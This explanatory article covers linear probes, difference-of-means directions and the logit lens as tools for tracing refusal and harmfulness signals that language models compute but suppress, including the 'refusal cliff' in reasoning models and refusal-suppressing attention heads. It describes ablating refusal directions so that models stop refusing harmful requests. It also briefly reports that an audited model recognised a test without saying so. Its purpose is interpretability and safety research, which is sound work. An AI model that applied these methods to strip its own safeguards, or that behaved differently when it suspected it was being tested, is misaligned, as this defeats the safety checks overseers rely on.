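# Using linear probes and activation analysis to locate suppressed signals in language models

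## What is a suppressed signal in a language model?

As a language model produces text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which often carry information that never reaches the text. The activations may indicate that a request is harmful while the model writes a helpful answer to it, or that a statement is false while the model asserts it. Researchers who study these suppressed signals try to find where in the computation the information is lost and which part of the model removes it. Their main tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict some property, such as whether the model is about to refuse, from the activations alone.

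*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) describes a suppressed signal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. One of these models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1, gave harmful answers to 32% of the plainly harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Yet while models of this sort wrote out their thinking about a harmful request, their activations predicted a refusal about as strongly as those of safer models from the same family. The prediction dropped sharply only at the last few tokens, which close the thinking, and then the model complied. The share of harmful answers fell when Yin and colleagues switched off a small set of the model's components, so the model's own computation had been keeping the refusal signal out of its answers.

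### How information moves through the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model), and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current one. Its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately, and often supplies stored facts. Neither part overwrites the vector: each adds its output to what is already there. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field, the result is a running sum, known as the residual stream. After two layers it is

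h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, a₁ and a₂ are the combined outputs of each layer's attention heads, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the MLP blocks. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which changes how much each term counts.) An activation, in what follows, is the value of this sum for one token at one layer. After the last layer the model converts the current token's vector into a score for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

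Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can trace a drop in some quantity between one layer and the next by checking which term lowered it. A drop from one token to the next needs a different explanation, because each token has its own sum and only attention heads carry information between tokens. The later token may have a low value because a head brought in something that cancels the signal, or because no head brought the signal over.

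Chat models wrap the user's request in a chat template. The template puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and more markers after it to close that turn and open the model's. The last token of the request is therefore a few tokens before the last token of the template, and both positions are important in this field. At the request's last token, the model has processed everything the user wrote. At the template's last token, which is a line break in Llama-3.1, the model computes the first token of its reply.

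An ordinary chat model replies to a request with the answer itself, so its first few words commit it to refusing or complying. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that refusal can therefore arise at the step from request to thinking, anywhere within the thinking, or at the step from thinking to answer.

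A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction for refusal by averaging a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then taking the difference. The strength of the refusal signal is how far a new activation lies along this direction. When they added the direction to the activations of Google's Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga and replied that the information could be dangerous. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction controlling refusal in this way may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

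Refusal is also distinct from harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted a second direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests. When they shifted the model's representation of a harmless request along this direction and asked whether the request could cause harm, the model changed its answer to yes. Shifting it along the refusal direction mostly produced refusals and left the answer about harm unchanged. A model can therefore lose either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal while keeping the other.

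### What counts as suppression

A signal is suppressed when three conditions hold:

1. It is readable from the activations at some token and layer.
2. It is weaker at a later token or layer, or missing from the output.
3. An identifiable part of the computation lowers it.

The requirement of an identifiable cause is the hardest to meet, and a falling probe score does not meet it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues trained chat models further on ordinary, harmless data, which made many of them refuse less. In those models, the harmfulness signal kept its full original strength at the request's last token, but the median model retained only 38% of it at the template's last token, which comes later. This drop does not establish whether anything suppressed the signal. Cao and colleagues note that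 their probe shows "what the model's states carry, not what the model uses".

To find what causes a behaviour, researchers change the model's computation and observe the effect. *Ablation* removes a component's output, or a direction, from the activations. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer and token in 13 open chat models, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the behaviour transfers too. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) patched activations from an intact run of a tiny two-layer bracket-matching model into a corrupted one. This restored the right answer only when the activations came from the second layer's attention or later. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations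 while the model runs. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), steering with refusal directions generally made models refuse requests they would otherwise accept, strongly in Llama models and only slightly in Gemma models.

### Four look-alikes

**A signal that never formed.** A model asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may name the wrong one because nothing in its parameters connects the club with Oasis, so it has no correct answer to suppress. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and calls it an empty shelf.

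A signal can be present in a model's activations but unused. Sharma and colleagues studied a model that had to close nested brackets in the right order, and a probe could estimate from its activations how many brackets were open (the correlation with the true depth was 0.67). When the researchers ablated the depth directions, accuracy on the harder versions of the task did not drop. However, further interventions suggested that the attention mechanism uses the same information to select which bracket to look back at, so the signal may not be entirely unused. A signal can also go unused because the output layer is not sensitive to the direction it lies in. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) documents this in Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. Early in training, a probe could detect from the activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, before the model's output layer expressed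 the difference.

A signal can be **outweighed** even when nothing lowers it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy example in which the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model scores option 0 as 0 and option 1 as Z − 2. Option 1 therefore scores −2 or −1, so the model always picks option 0. The correct answer can still be read exactly from option 1's final score, which is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, but a constant preference for option 0 decides the output.

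A signal can be reversed instead of suppressed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They then put a short exchange before the questions, in which the user declares that it is opposite day and the model gives a couple of reversed answers. After this exchange, the false answers lay further along the factuality direction than the true ones. Suppression would shrink the gap between the probe's scores for true and false answers towards zero. Here the gap changed sign, so the activations still usefully separated true from false, but with the labels swapped.

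### What "where" can mean

A claim about where a signal weakens may refer to a token position, a layer or a component, and identifying one does not identify the others.

Yin and colleagues found the drop at the end of the model's thinking. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), who also worked with DeepSeek's distilled models, placed the critical loss at the first token the model generates. A signal can also be located by layer, at a fixed token. Cao and colleagues compared fine-tunes that had lost some refusal with fine-tunes that had kept it, and found that the two groups diverged between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, depending on the model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) takes a different kind of reading with the logit lens, which runs an intermediate activation through the model's output layer as if the model had to choose its next token there. In a 28-layer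 Qwen model, the word "sorry" became the top choice only at layers 22 and 23. The layer where the word first ranks highest may not be where the model's computation settles on refusing, and the paper states explicitly that the method does not identify such a point.

The third condition for suppression can be tested only at the level of components, the attention heads and MLP blocks that add to the residual stream. A signal can also drop in a different place from where the cause lies. An attention head that lowers the refusal signal at the end of the thinking may be using information it copied from hundreds of tokens earlier, and a probe on the last layer will detect a drop that happened many layers before, in the middle of the model.

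### Why the output is not enough

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused to explain how to rob a bank. After Cao and colleagues trained it for 200 steps on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers, it gave a plan for the robbery. The same amount of training on maths word problems left the refusal in place. The compliant answer alone doesn't show whether the model's activations had stopped separating harmful requests from harmless ones, or still separated them but the model refused less. The refusal rate doesn't distinguish these cases either. The difference matters because the fix would be to restore the distinction in the first case and to repair whatever turns it into a refusal in the second.

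A model's activations can also contain information about the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model chose the wrong one of about fifty candidates. In one test condition, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct candidate on 74% of those trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Factual errors show most clearly that the right repair depends on the cause, because the same remedy has been tested on errors with two different causes. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question six times. If it never answered correctly, they classed the fact as unknown. If it answered correctly every time but then failed under a slightly different prompt, they classed the failure as an error despite knowledge. Adding an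 instruction to answer factually and precisely corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model and the setting, but never more than 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. Calderon and colleagues make the same distinction for larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts in their benchmark, but failed to recall 25–33% of them unless they could generate reasoning before answering. Letting models do so recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not directly recall, whereas more training data would do little for those failures.

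Both of these studies sorted errors by questioning the model repeatedly, without looking inside it. Behavioural tests like these can separate a fact the model lacks from one it holds but fails to give. They can't determine whether a fact that comes out under one prompt but not another was suppressed, unused or outweighed, and these cases also need different remedies. Switching off a component helps if that component was lowering the signal. If the signal was intact but outweighed, there is no suppressing component to find, and the remedy is to change the competing influence.

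## How does a linear probe read a signal, and what does its score mean?

Researchers have to measure a signal before they can ask whether it was suppressed, unused or outweighed. A linear probe measures it by multiplying each number in an activation by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. A high total counts as evidence that the property being probed for is present. The meaning of the total depends on which examples, token, layer and fitting method the researcher chooses.

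### Building a probe

A probe learns from examples that have the property and examples that lack it. For their harmfulness probes, Cao and colleagues took 720 harmful requests from two public test sets and 720 harmless ones from general instruction data. They fitted the probes on 432 requests of each kind and kept the other 288 of each for evaluation.

The probe will use any difference between the two groups, so the groups should differ in little besides the property. If the harmful requests were shorter, a probe that detects length would appear to detect harm. Cao and colleagues checked for this with 202 pairs of requests matched in word count, and their probes separated those just as well. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, addressed a subtler shortcut. They trained probes for truth on statements about which country a city is in. In the true statements, the city and country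 are closely associated, so a probe could succeed by detecting that association instead of truth. Adding the same statements with "not" removes the shortcut, because a closely associated city and country make those statements false.

Next, the researcher records the activation for every example at the same layer and the same kind of token. Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find a suitable token. They gave Llama-2-13B a false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same statement about Toronto, and measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". Replacing activations at the end of the statement had a strong effect, so they trained their probes on activations from the closing full stop. When they plotted activations from the last word instead, the statements sometimes clustered by that word, with all those ending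 in "China" together.

Some researchers average over tokens. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the options and chose the average of all tokens at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. Averaging may classify better, but it can't show at which token a signal weakens.

The most common way to find the weights is logistic regression, which turns the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

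Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. Fitting means finding the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible, as set out in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026):

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 if example i has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The sum grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, and α sets how heavily.

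The penalty matters because a probe has so much freedom. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it has 4,096 weights, and Cao and colleagues fitted theirs on 864 requests. With more weights than examples, some choice of weights will separate almost any labelling, including a random one, so a perfect result on the fitting data is worth nothing. (Control tasks, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews, use random labels to measure how much a probe can simply memorise.)

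A more powerful classifier might find more than a linear probe, but it might also work the property out for itself instead of reading it from the activations. A linear probe can only pick up what the activations already represent in a simple form. Attention heads and the output layer also read the residual stream through linear maps, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that this forces the model to store usable features along consistent directions. A failed probe still does not prove that the information is absent. In the same paper, a small transformer with a nonlinear output layer, trained on modular division, reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%.

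Researchers usually fit one probe per layer and then pick a layer. They should use validation data to pick it, separate from the data used to fit and test the probes. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) follows this rule. It also reports the result for the layer that did best on the test set, but warns that this is not a valid way to choose a layer.

The rule for choosing which layer to probe can change the findings a good deal. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical text and tested them on other styles using AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Picking the best layer separately for each style gave an average AUROC drop of 0.095. Picking it on textbook text alone, the only option without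 data from the other styles, gave a drop of 0.160.

A signal may also form before the layer where it is read best. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* describes a readout of ten categories of harm from the last prompt token in Qwen2.5-7B. Layer 22 was chosen through validation and had an average AUROC of 0.937, but the first layer already reached 0.903.

The final step is to test the probe on examples from sources not used to train it. Cao and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on held-out requests from the sources they were trained on, but on the original models their AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96 for harmful and ordinary requests from other sources. Some of the near-perfect separation therefore depended on where the requests came from.

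### Difference of means

The main alternative to logistic regression needs no fitting. It is the difference between the two groups' average activations, the same calculation that gave the refusal direction:

direction = μ₊ − μ₋

An activation's score is its dot product with the probe's direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if the examples come in pairs, subtracting one member's activation from the other's cancels whatever the two share.

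Arditi and colleagues computed that direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, with one candidate for each layer at each template token after the request. They used 64 further requests to choose among the candidates, testing whether ablating each direction stopped refusals and adding it caused them, with little other change to the model. This method selects for influence on behaviour, unlike picking the layer where a probe classifies best.

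The two methods can give different directions even with unlimited data. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a hypothetical case, which is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. A true statement contributes (1, 0) and a false one (−1, 0). The statement's topic, which has nothing to do with truth, also adds −2, 0 or 2 times (1, 1). The possible activations are then:

- true: (−1, −2), (1, 0), (3, 2)
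- false: (−3, −2), (−1, 0), (1, 2)

The difference of means is (2, 0), exactly the direction of truth. But a classifier with these weights uses only the first number, and the groups overlap there, with values of −1, 1 and 3 for true statements and −3, −1 and 1 for false ones. The weights (1, −1) cancel out the topic, so every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores −1. Logistic regression with a light penalty tends toward those weights.

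The two directions have different effects when used to intervene. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement (−1, 0) gives (1, 0), the true statement on the same topic. Adding (1, −1), the direction that classifies better, gives (0, −1), which also has the truth component of a true statement but has a shifted topic, so this direction is less precise for steering.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in real models. They built a series of directions,

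w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ records how widely activations spread within each group and I is the identity matrix. A small λ discounts the directions in which a group spreads widely, as (1, −1) does above. A very large λ gives back the difference of means. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of steering so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness and for sentiment, in all three models they studied, the direction that classified best was not the one that steered best, and steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means. The result applies to this family of directions, computed by formula, and they don't extend it to trained logistic probes.

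The two directions are more alike when the groups separate more cleanly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. For compassion, the average was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the groups overlapped more, it was 0.80. The choice of method may hardly matter for tracking a drop, though it matters more for ablation or steering. In the models whose refusals had weakened, Cao and colleagues measured almost the same drop at the template's last token with either method.

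### What a single score shows

Take a probe trained to predict refusal from a two-number activation, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. At one token the activation is (2, 0.5):

2 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, and sigmoid(2.5) ≈ 0.92

At a later token it is (0.5, 1.0):

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.0 − 1 = −1, and sigmoid(−1) ≈ 0.27

The score has fallen by 3.5, with 3 of that coming from the first number and 0.5 from the second. The later activation therefore lies on the other side of the probe's boundary, among the activations that were associated with compliance in the training data.

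The probe's 27% probability describes examples like the ones it was fitted on, and an activation from another token may not resemble them, so it doesn't establish that the model now has a 27% chance of refusing. The drop also doesn't show that anything suppressed the signal, since the later token may never have received it. The information may still be there in a form that this probe misses. For example, adding (1, 2) to any activation leaves the score unchanged, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the probe can't detect changes along that direction.

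If the two activations came from the same token at successive layers, the layer between them must have added (−1.5, 0.5). Taking the dot product of each component's contribution with w would then show which component lowered the score.

The sigmoid can also make a steady decline look sudden. Suppose the score falls in equal steps over three tokens, from 6 to 2.5 to −1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.998, 0.92 and 0.27, so a chart of them shows a small drop followed by a large one. Anyone looking for the token where a signal weakens should check both the scores and the probabilities.

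Raw scores have no natural unit, so Cao and colleagues rescaled theirs so that the original model's average harmless request scored 0 and its average harmful request scored 1. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on everyday instructions, the score at the template's last token fell from 0.65 to 0.01 for a request for tools that scrape email addresses, and the model complied. But a large fall in the score does not always make the model comply. For a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model still declined, though with a warning instead of its stock refusal.

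### Ranking, separation and threshold

Researchers summarise a probe's scores over many examples in three ways, and the three can disagree.

AUROC measures how well a probe's scores rank harmful requests above harmless ones. It is 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance and 1 if every harmful request outscores every harmless one. It doesn't measure how large the gaps between scores are.

The separation, written d′, measures the gap:

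d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within a group.

The decision threshold is the score above which the probe's user classifies a request as harmful. The default for logistic regression is a score of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, but the right threshold depends on which mistakes are worse. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B has two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as one the model would refuse if the probability is at least 0.97, and as one it would answer if the probability is at most 0.21. In between, the system lets the model start its response and checks the opening words.

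To see how the measures come apart, suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold sits at 0. Then consider two changes to the model:

| | Original | Harmful scores fall by 3 | All scores fall by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harmless score | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Mean harmful score | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| d′ | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| AUROC | above 0.9999 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |
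| Harmful requests missed at threshold 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle column, the separation has halved and the probe misses half the harmful requests, but the ranking is still close to perfect. Moving the threshold to −1.5 would reduce the misses to about 7% but would also flag about 7% of harmless requests. In the last column, the model distinguishes the groups exactly as well as before, but the threshold fails just as badly as in the middle column.

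Cao and colleagues' results look like the middle column. At the template's last token, in the models that had begun to refuse less, AUROC never fell below 0.981, but the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. No harmless request crossed it. Separation fell because the gap between the means shrank to about half its original size, and because the scores' spread grew by a factor of 1.3 as some harmful requests moved much further than others.

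Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found a similar failure after a harsher treatment. They trained six models on a hundred harmful requests with compliant answers, which almost eliminated refusal. The original probes still ranked prompts well (AUROC 0.750 to 0.995 over 72 measurements), but in 49 of the 72 the old threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly, and it did worse the further the scores had moved. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts alone gave accuracies from 0.45 to 0.97, so the failure is not always easy to repair.

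Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets, even when the model stays the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one test set caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

If a paper uses only AUROC to conclude that harmfulness "remains decodable", the separation between harmful and harmless inputs may still have shrunk a lot. The separation may also be unchanged when a paper reports that a probe "stopped detecting harm", if that result depends on a threshold. Neither AUROC nor a threshold result measures how much separation the model's later layers need.

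### Frozen and refitted probes

After training changes a model, a researcher can apply the old probe unchanged to test whether it still reads the signal, or fit a new one to test whether any linear probe can.

If further training moved the whole contrast between refused and accepted requests onto the direction (1, 2), the frozen toy probe with w = (2, −1) would give both groups the same average score. A refitted probe would separate them as well as before, because the signal would have changed direction without weakening.

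In the models whose refusals had weakened, Cao and colleagues measured 0.38 of the original separation at the template's last token with a frozen probe, and 0.67 with a refitted one. So part of the apparent loss came from a change in how the model lays the information out, and the refitted linear probe could not recover the rest.

Some of the frozen probe's loss has nothing to do with harm. For comparison, Cao and colleagues froze a probe for whether a request is long or short, and in the same models it kept only 0.58 of its separation at the template's last token. Training a model on new answers therefore changes the activations at this token in general. The harmfulness probe's further drop to 0.38 points to refusal in particular, as does the much higher 0.87 it kept in models that went on refusing.

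Cao and colleagues fitted one probe at the request's last token and another at the template's last token, and each of these figures compares a probe's result with the same probe's result on the original model. The figures therefore don't show whether a signal fades between the request and the template. Tracking one score across the text, for example by running one probe along a reasoning model's chain of thought, means using a frozen probe in a new setting at every token. If the score drops, the signal may have weakened or the model may represent it differently at that token, and refitting the probe there helps to tell which.

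### Readouts that need no labels

All these probes depend on labelled examples. The logit lens avoids them by borrowing the model's own output layer:

word scores = LayerNorm(h) · W

W is the output layer's matrix. Applying it to an intermediate activation amounts to supposing that the remaining layers add nothing.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* traces the word "sorry" in 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". The word was top-ranked in none of them at layer 18, in 14 by layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23. The layer at which the tokens that open the refusal itself, such as "cannot", first ranked top varied more, falling between layers 19 and 27 in nine of the ten cases that the paper traces in detail.

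There is good reason for the paper's warning against taking these layers as the point of decision. The lens read "sorry" after the model had already written "I'm", when a refusal was well under way. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, already predicted whether it would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.993. (That probe also worked best at layer 22, so its head start is in tokens rather than in layers.)

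The logit lens has more basic problems. Early and middle layers may store information in a different format from the one the output layer decodes. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of two families of open models, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had last read. Even where its output looked sensible, the lens systematically favoured some words over others.

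Their remedy, the tuned lens, translates each layer's activation before decoding it:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Belrose and colleagues trained them on ordinary text to match the model's final prediction, so this method needs no labels either. Its predictions were more accurate and much less biased than the logit lens's. The improvement may not extend beyond text. *LatentLens* (2026) tested the tuned lens on image tokens in four combinations of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens did slightly better than the plain logit lens in one combination and worse in the other three.

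The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which is a drawback when looking for suppressed signals. If late layers regularly reverse an early tendency, the lens's translator can learn to anticipate the reversal, and the early tendency will disappear from the readout. The plain logit lens is cruder but avoids this problem because it has no trained translator. Both lenses work only for signals that correspond to words the model might write next, and a signal such as "this request is harmful" may not.

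Saurez and colleagues build probes from class names, without labelled examples. They take the model's activation for a name such as "France", subtract the average activation over all the class names, and use the result as a probe for passages that only imply the class, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

Other tools try to describe a whole activation instead of testing for one property. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large set. The one that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* uses for Qwen2.5-7B has 131,072 features. Researchers don't have to name the features in advance, so they can find signals that no one thought to train a probe for, but they have to work out afterwards what each feature represents. In that study, one late-layer feature was associated with refusal openings. It was active at 49% of the first four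 positions of replies sampled at the ordinary temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and at 41% when the researchers doubled it. Saurez and colleagues cite evidence that such features do not consistently beat simple linear probes as detectors.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning an activation into a written description. One language model writes the description and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. The two train together, which rewards descriptions that carry information about the activation. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed signs that the model recognised a test without writing so. Finding this signal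 didn't require a labelled example of it. But the descriptions don't measure a signal on a fixed scale, so a researcher who wants to say how much it fell, and at which token, still needs something like a probe.

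## How was a lost refusal traced to particular attention heads?

In a paper published in October 2025, Yin and colleagues ran a frozen probe along the thinking of several reasoning models and found that its score fell. They used the same probe's weights to pick out attention heads that push against refusal, then removed particular heads and developed an efficient way to retrain the models.

### The probe

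The models came from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Skywork and Phi families. The two that matter most here, both from DeepSeek, are the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that refused too little and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Yin and colleagues fitted a logistic-regression probe on 256 examples. The positive examples were harmful instructions from AdvBench that the model had refused, meaning that a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" appeared in the first 32 tokens of its answer. The negative examples were harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, that the model had answered. For each example, they fed the model the request, the chain of thought and the formatting tokens that close the thinking, then recorded the last layer's activation at the final token, just before the answer begins. The probe classified more than 95% of the validation examples correctly,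 and Yin and colleagues report that it also generalised well to JailbreakBench.

The two groups differ in much more than refusal. Every refused request is harmful and comes from AdvBench, and every answered request is harmless and comes from UltraChat. A probe that detected harm, or just AdvBench's wording, could also reach 95%. The Llama model complied with about a third of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, so a cleaner comparison was possible between harmful requests it refused and harmful requests it answered.

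The training was also very short. The probe was fitted on 80% of the 256 examples with a batch size of 256, so each of the five passes through the data updated the weights once. (If there were 256 examples of each kind, the probe had ten updates.) At the learning rate they used, an update moves each weight by about 0.001, while the default random starting values for a probe with 4,096 weights range up to about 0.016. The final weights may therefore still largely reflect their random starting values. That does little harm when two groups are far apart, but it adds noise when the same weights are used to score a single attention head.

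### The refusal cliff

On harmful requests, the probe's refusal score in the poorly aligned models rose early in the thinking, stayed high, and then fell sharply at the closing tokens. Yin and colleagues call this fall the *refusal cliff*. Better-aligned models showed little or no fall. The fall was larger in deeper layers, and cutting the thinking short made it smaller.

The fall in the score at the closing formatting tokens depends on what came before them and on how the model was trained. Better-aligned models also close their thinking with formatting tokens, but their scores stay high. In a poorly aligned model, the score falls less at the same closing tokens when the chain of thought is shorter. These comparisons count against the explanation that formatting tokens have unusual activations that lower the score whatever the model is about to do.

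The low score at the bottom of the cliff is to be expected. Yin and colleagues fitted the probe at exactly this token and at the last layer, where the activation largely determines the next word, so if the probe works at all, it has to score low when a model is about to comply. The plateau is surprising, but the probe is least reliable there. None of its training examples came from the middle of the thinking, where the model is about to write neither an apology nor an answer. Since every refused request in the training data was also harmful, a high score in mid-thinking may indicate that the request is harmful rather than that a refusal is coming.

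If the plateau is a refusal signal, something removes it at the end, but if it is a harmfulness signal, the refusal may never have formed.

Detecting harm alone doesn't easily explain the whole curve, though, because the request is just as harmful at the last token as before. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured how well probes could separate harmful from harmless requests at six positions in the output of Qwen models that can think before they answer. The separation was weaker in mid-thinking and recovered at the start of the answer, which is roughly the reverse of the cliff. The models differ, but the result suggests that Yin and colleagues' probe was detecting something besides harm when its score fell. A more direct test would be to train new probes at mid-thinking tokens, on harmful requests only, to predict whether the model eventually refuses.

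### Scoring each head

The residual stream is a sum, so the probe's score can be split up in the same way. At the final token,

score = w·(head 1) + w·(head 2) + … + w·(everything else) + b

where each head stands for the vector that it adds to the stream. A head with a negative dot product lowers the refusal score. Yin and colleagues call the heads with the most negative values *refusal suppression heads*.

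The toy probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1 gave the later of its two activations, (0.5, 1.0), a score of −1 and a refusal probability of 0.27. Suppose that this activation is the sum of two parts:

- head A: (−1.2, 0.4)
- everything else: (1.7, 0.6)

Head A contributes 2 × (−1.2) − 0.4 = −2.8. Everything else contributes 2 × 1.7 − 0.6 = 2.8, and the constant subtracts 1. Without head A, the score would be 1.8 and the probability of refusal would be 0.86, so on this arithmetic head A alone turns a likely refusal into a likely answer.

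The calculation takes little compute because one run of the model gives a score for every head. But it leaves out several things that can change the result.

Yin and colleagues' formula adds the constant b to each head's score, so head A would get −3.8 instead of −2.8. This doesn't change the ranking, but it can change the sign of a score. A head that contributes +0.5 would get −0.5 and look like a suppressor. Taking a fixed percentage of heads from the bottom of the ranking avoids this problem, but counting the heads with negative scores doesn't.

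Layer normalisation also rescales the vector before it reaches the next component. Head A's output points against the rest of the vector, so removing it lengthens the vector from 1.12 to 1.80. If normalisation shrinks it back to 1.12, the activation becomes (1.05, 0.37) instead of (1.7, 0.6), and the probability rises only to 0.68.

The dot product also leaves out any effect a head has through later layers. An early head might score close to zero because it writes almost nothing along the refusal direction, yet still supply the information that a later component turns into a refusal.

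Finally, a score at the last token does not explain a fall between two tokens. In the toy example, the score falls from 2.5 at the earlier token to −1 at the later one. Suppose head A contributed −2.8 at both. The other components must then have contributed 6.3 at the earlier token and 2.8 at the later one, which accounts for the whole fall of 3.5. Removing head A would still raise the final probability to 0.86, even though head A did not cause the fall. Finding the heads that cause a cliff requires comparing each head's contribution on the plateau with its contribution at the end.

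This possibility is realistic because components that oppose a model's prediction are common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a finding by Oskin that, across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as those in its favour. The paper's own experiments indicate that this opposition is already present in the intact model. Finding heads with negative refusal scores in a model that complies too often is therefore weak evidence that those heads cause the problem. Their scores would have to be more negative than in a model that refuses properly.

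### The missing MLP blocks

In the toy example, "everything else" includes the MLP blocks. Yin and colleagues focused on attention heads and list the MLP blocks among the parts of the model they left underexplored.

Weng and colleagues examined both kinds of component in 18 chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to measure how strongly the residual stream favours words that begin a refusal over words that begin an answer:

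refusal evidence = log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words)

They scored each attention layer and each MLP block by how much adding its output changed this quantity. They then subtracted the average change on harmless requests from the average change on harmful ones, so that a component wouldn't score highly just for making refusal more likely on all requests. Unlike a dot product with the component's output, this measure accounts for normalisation.

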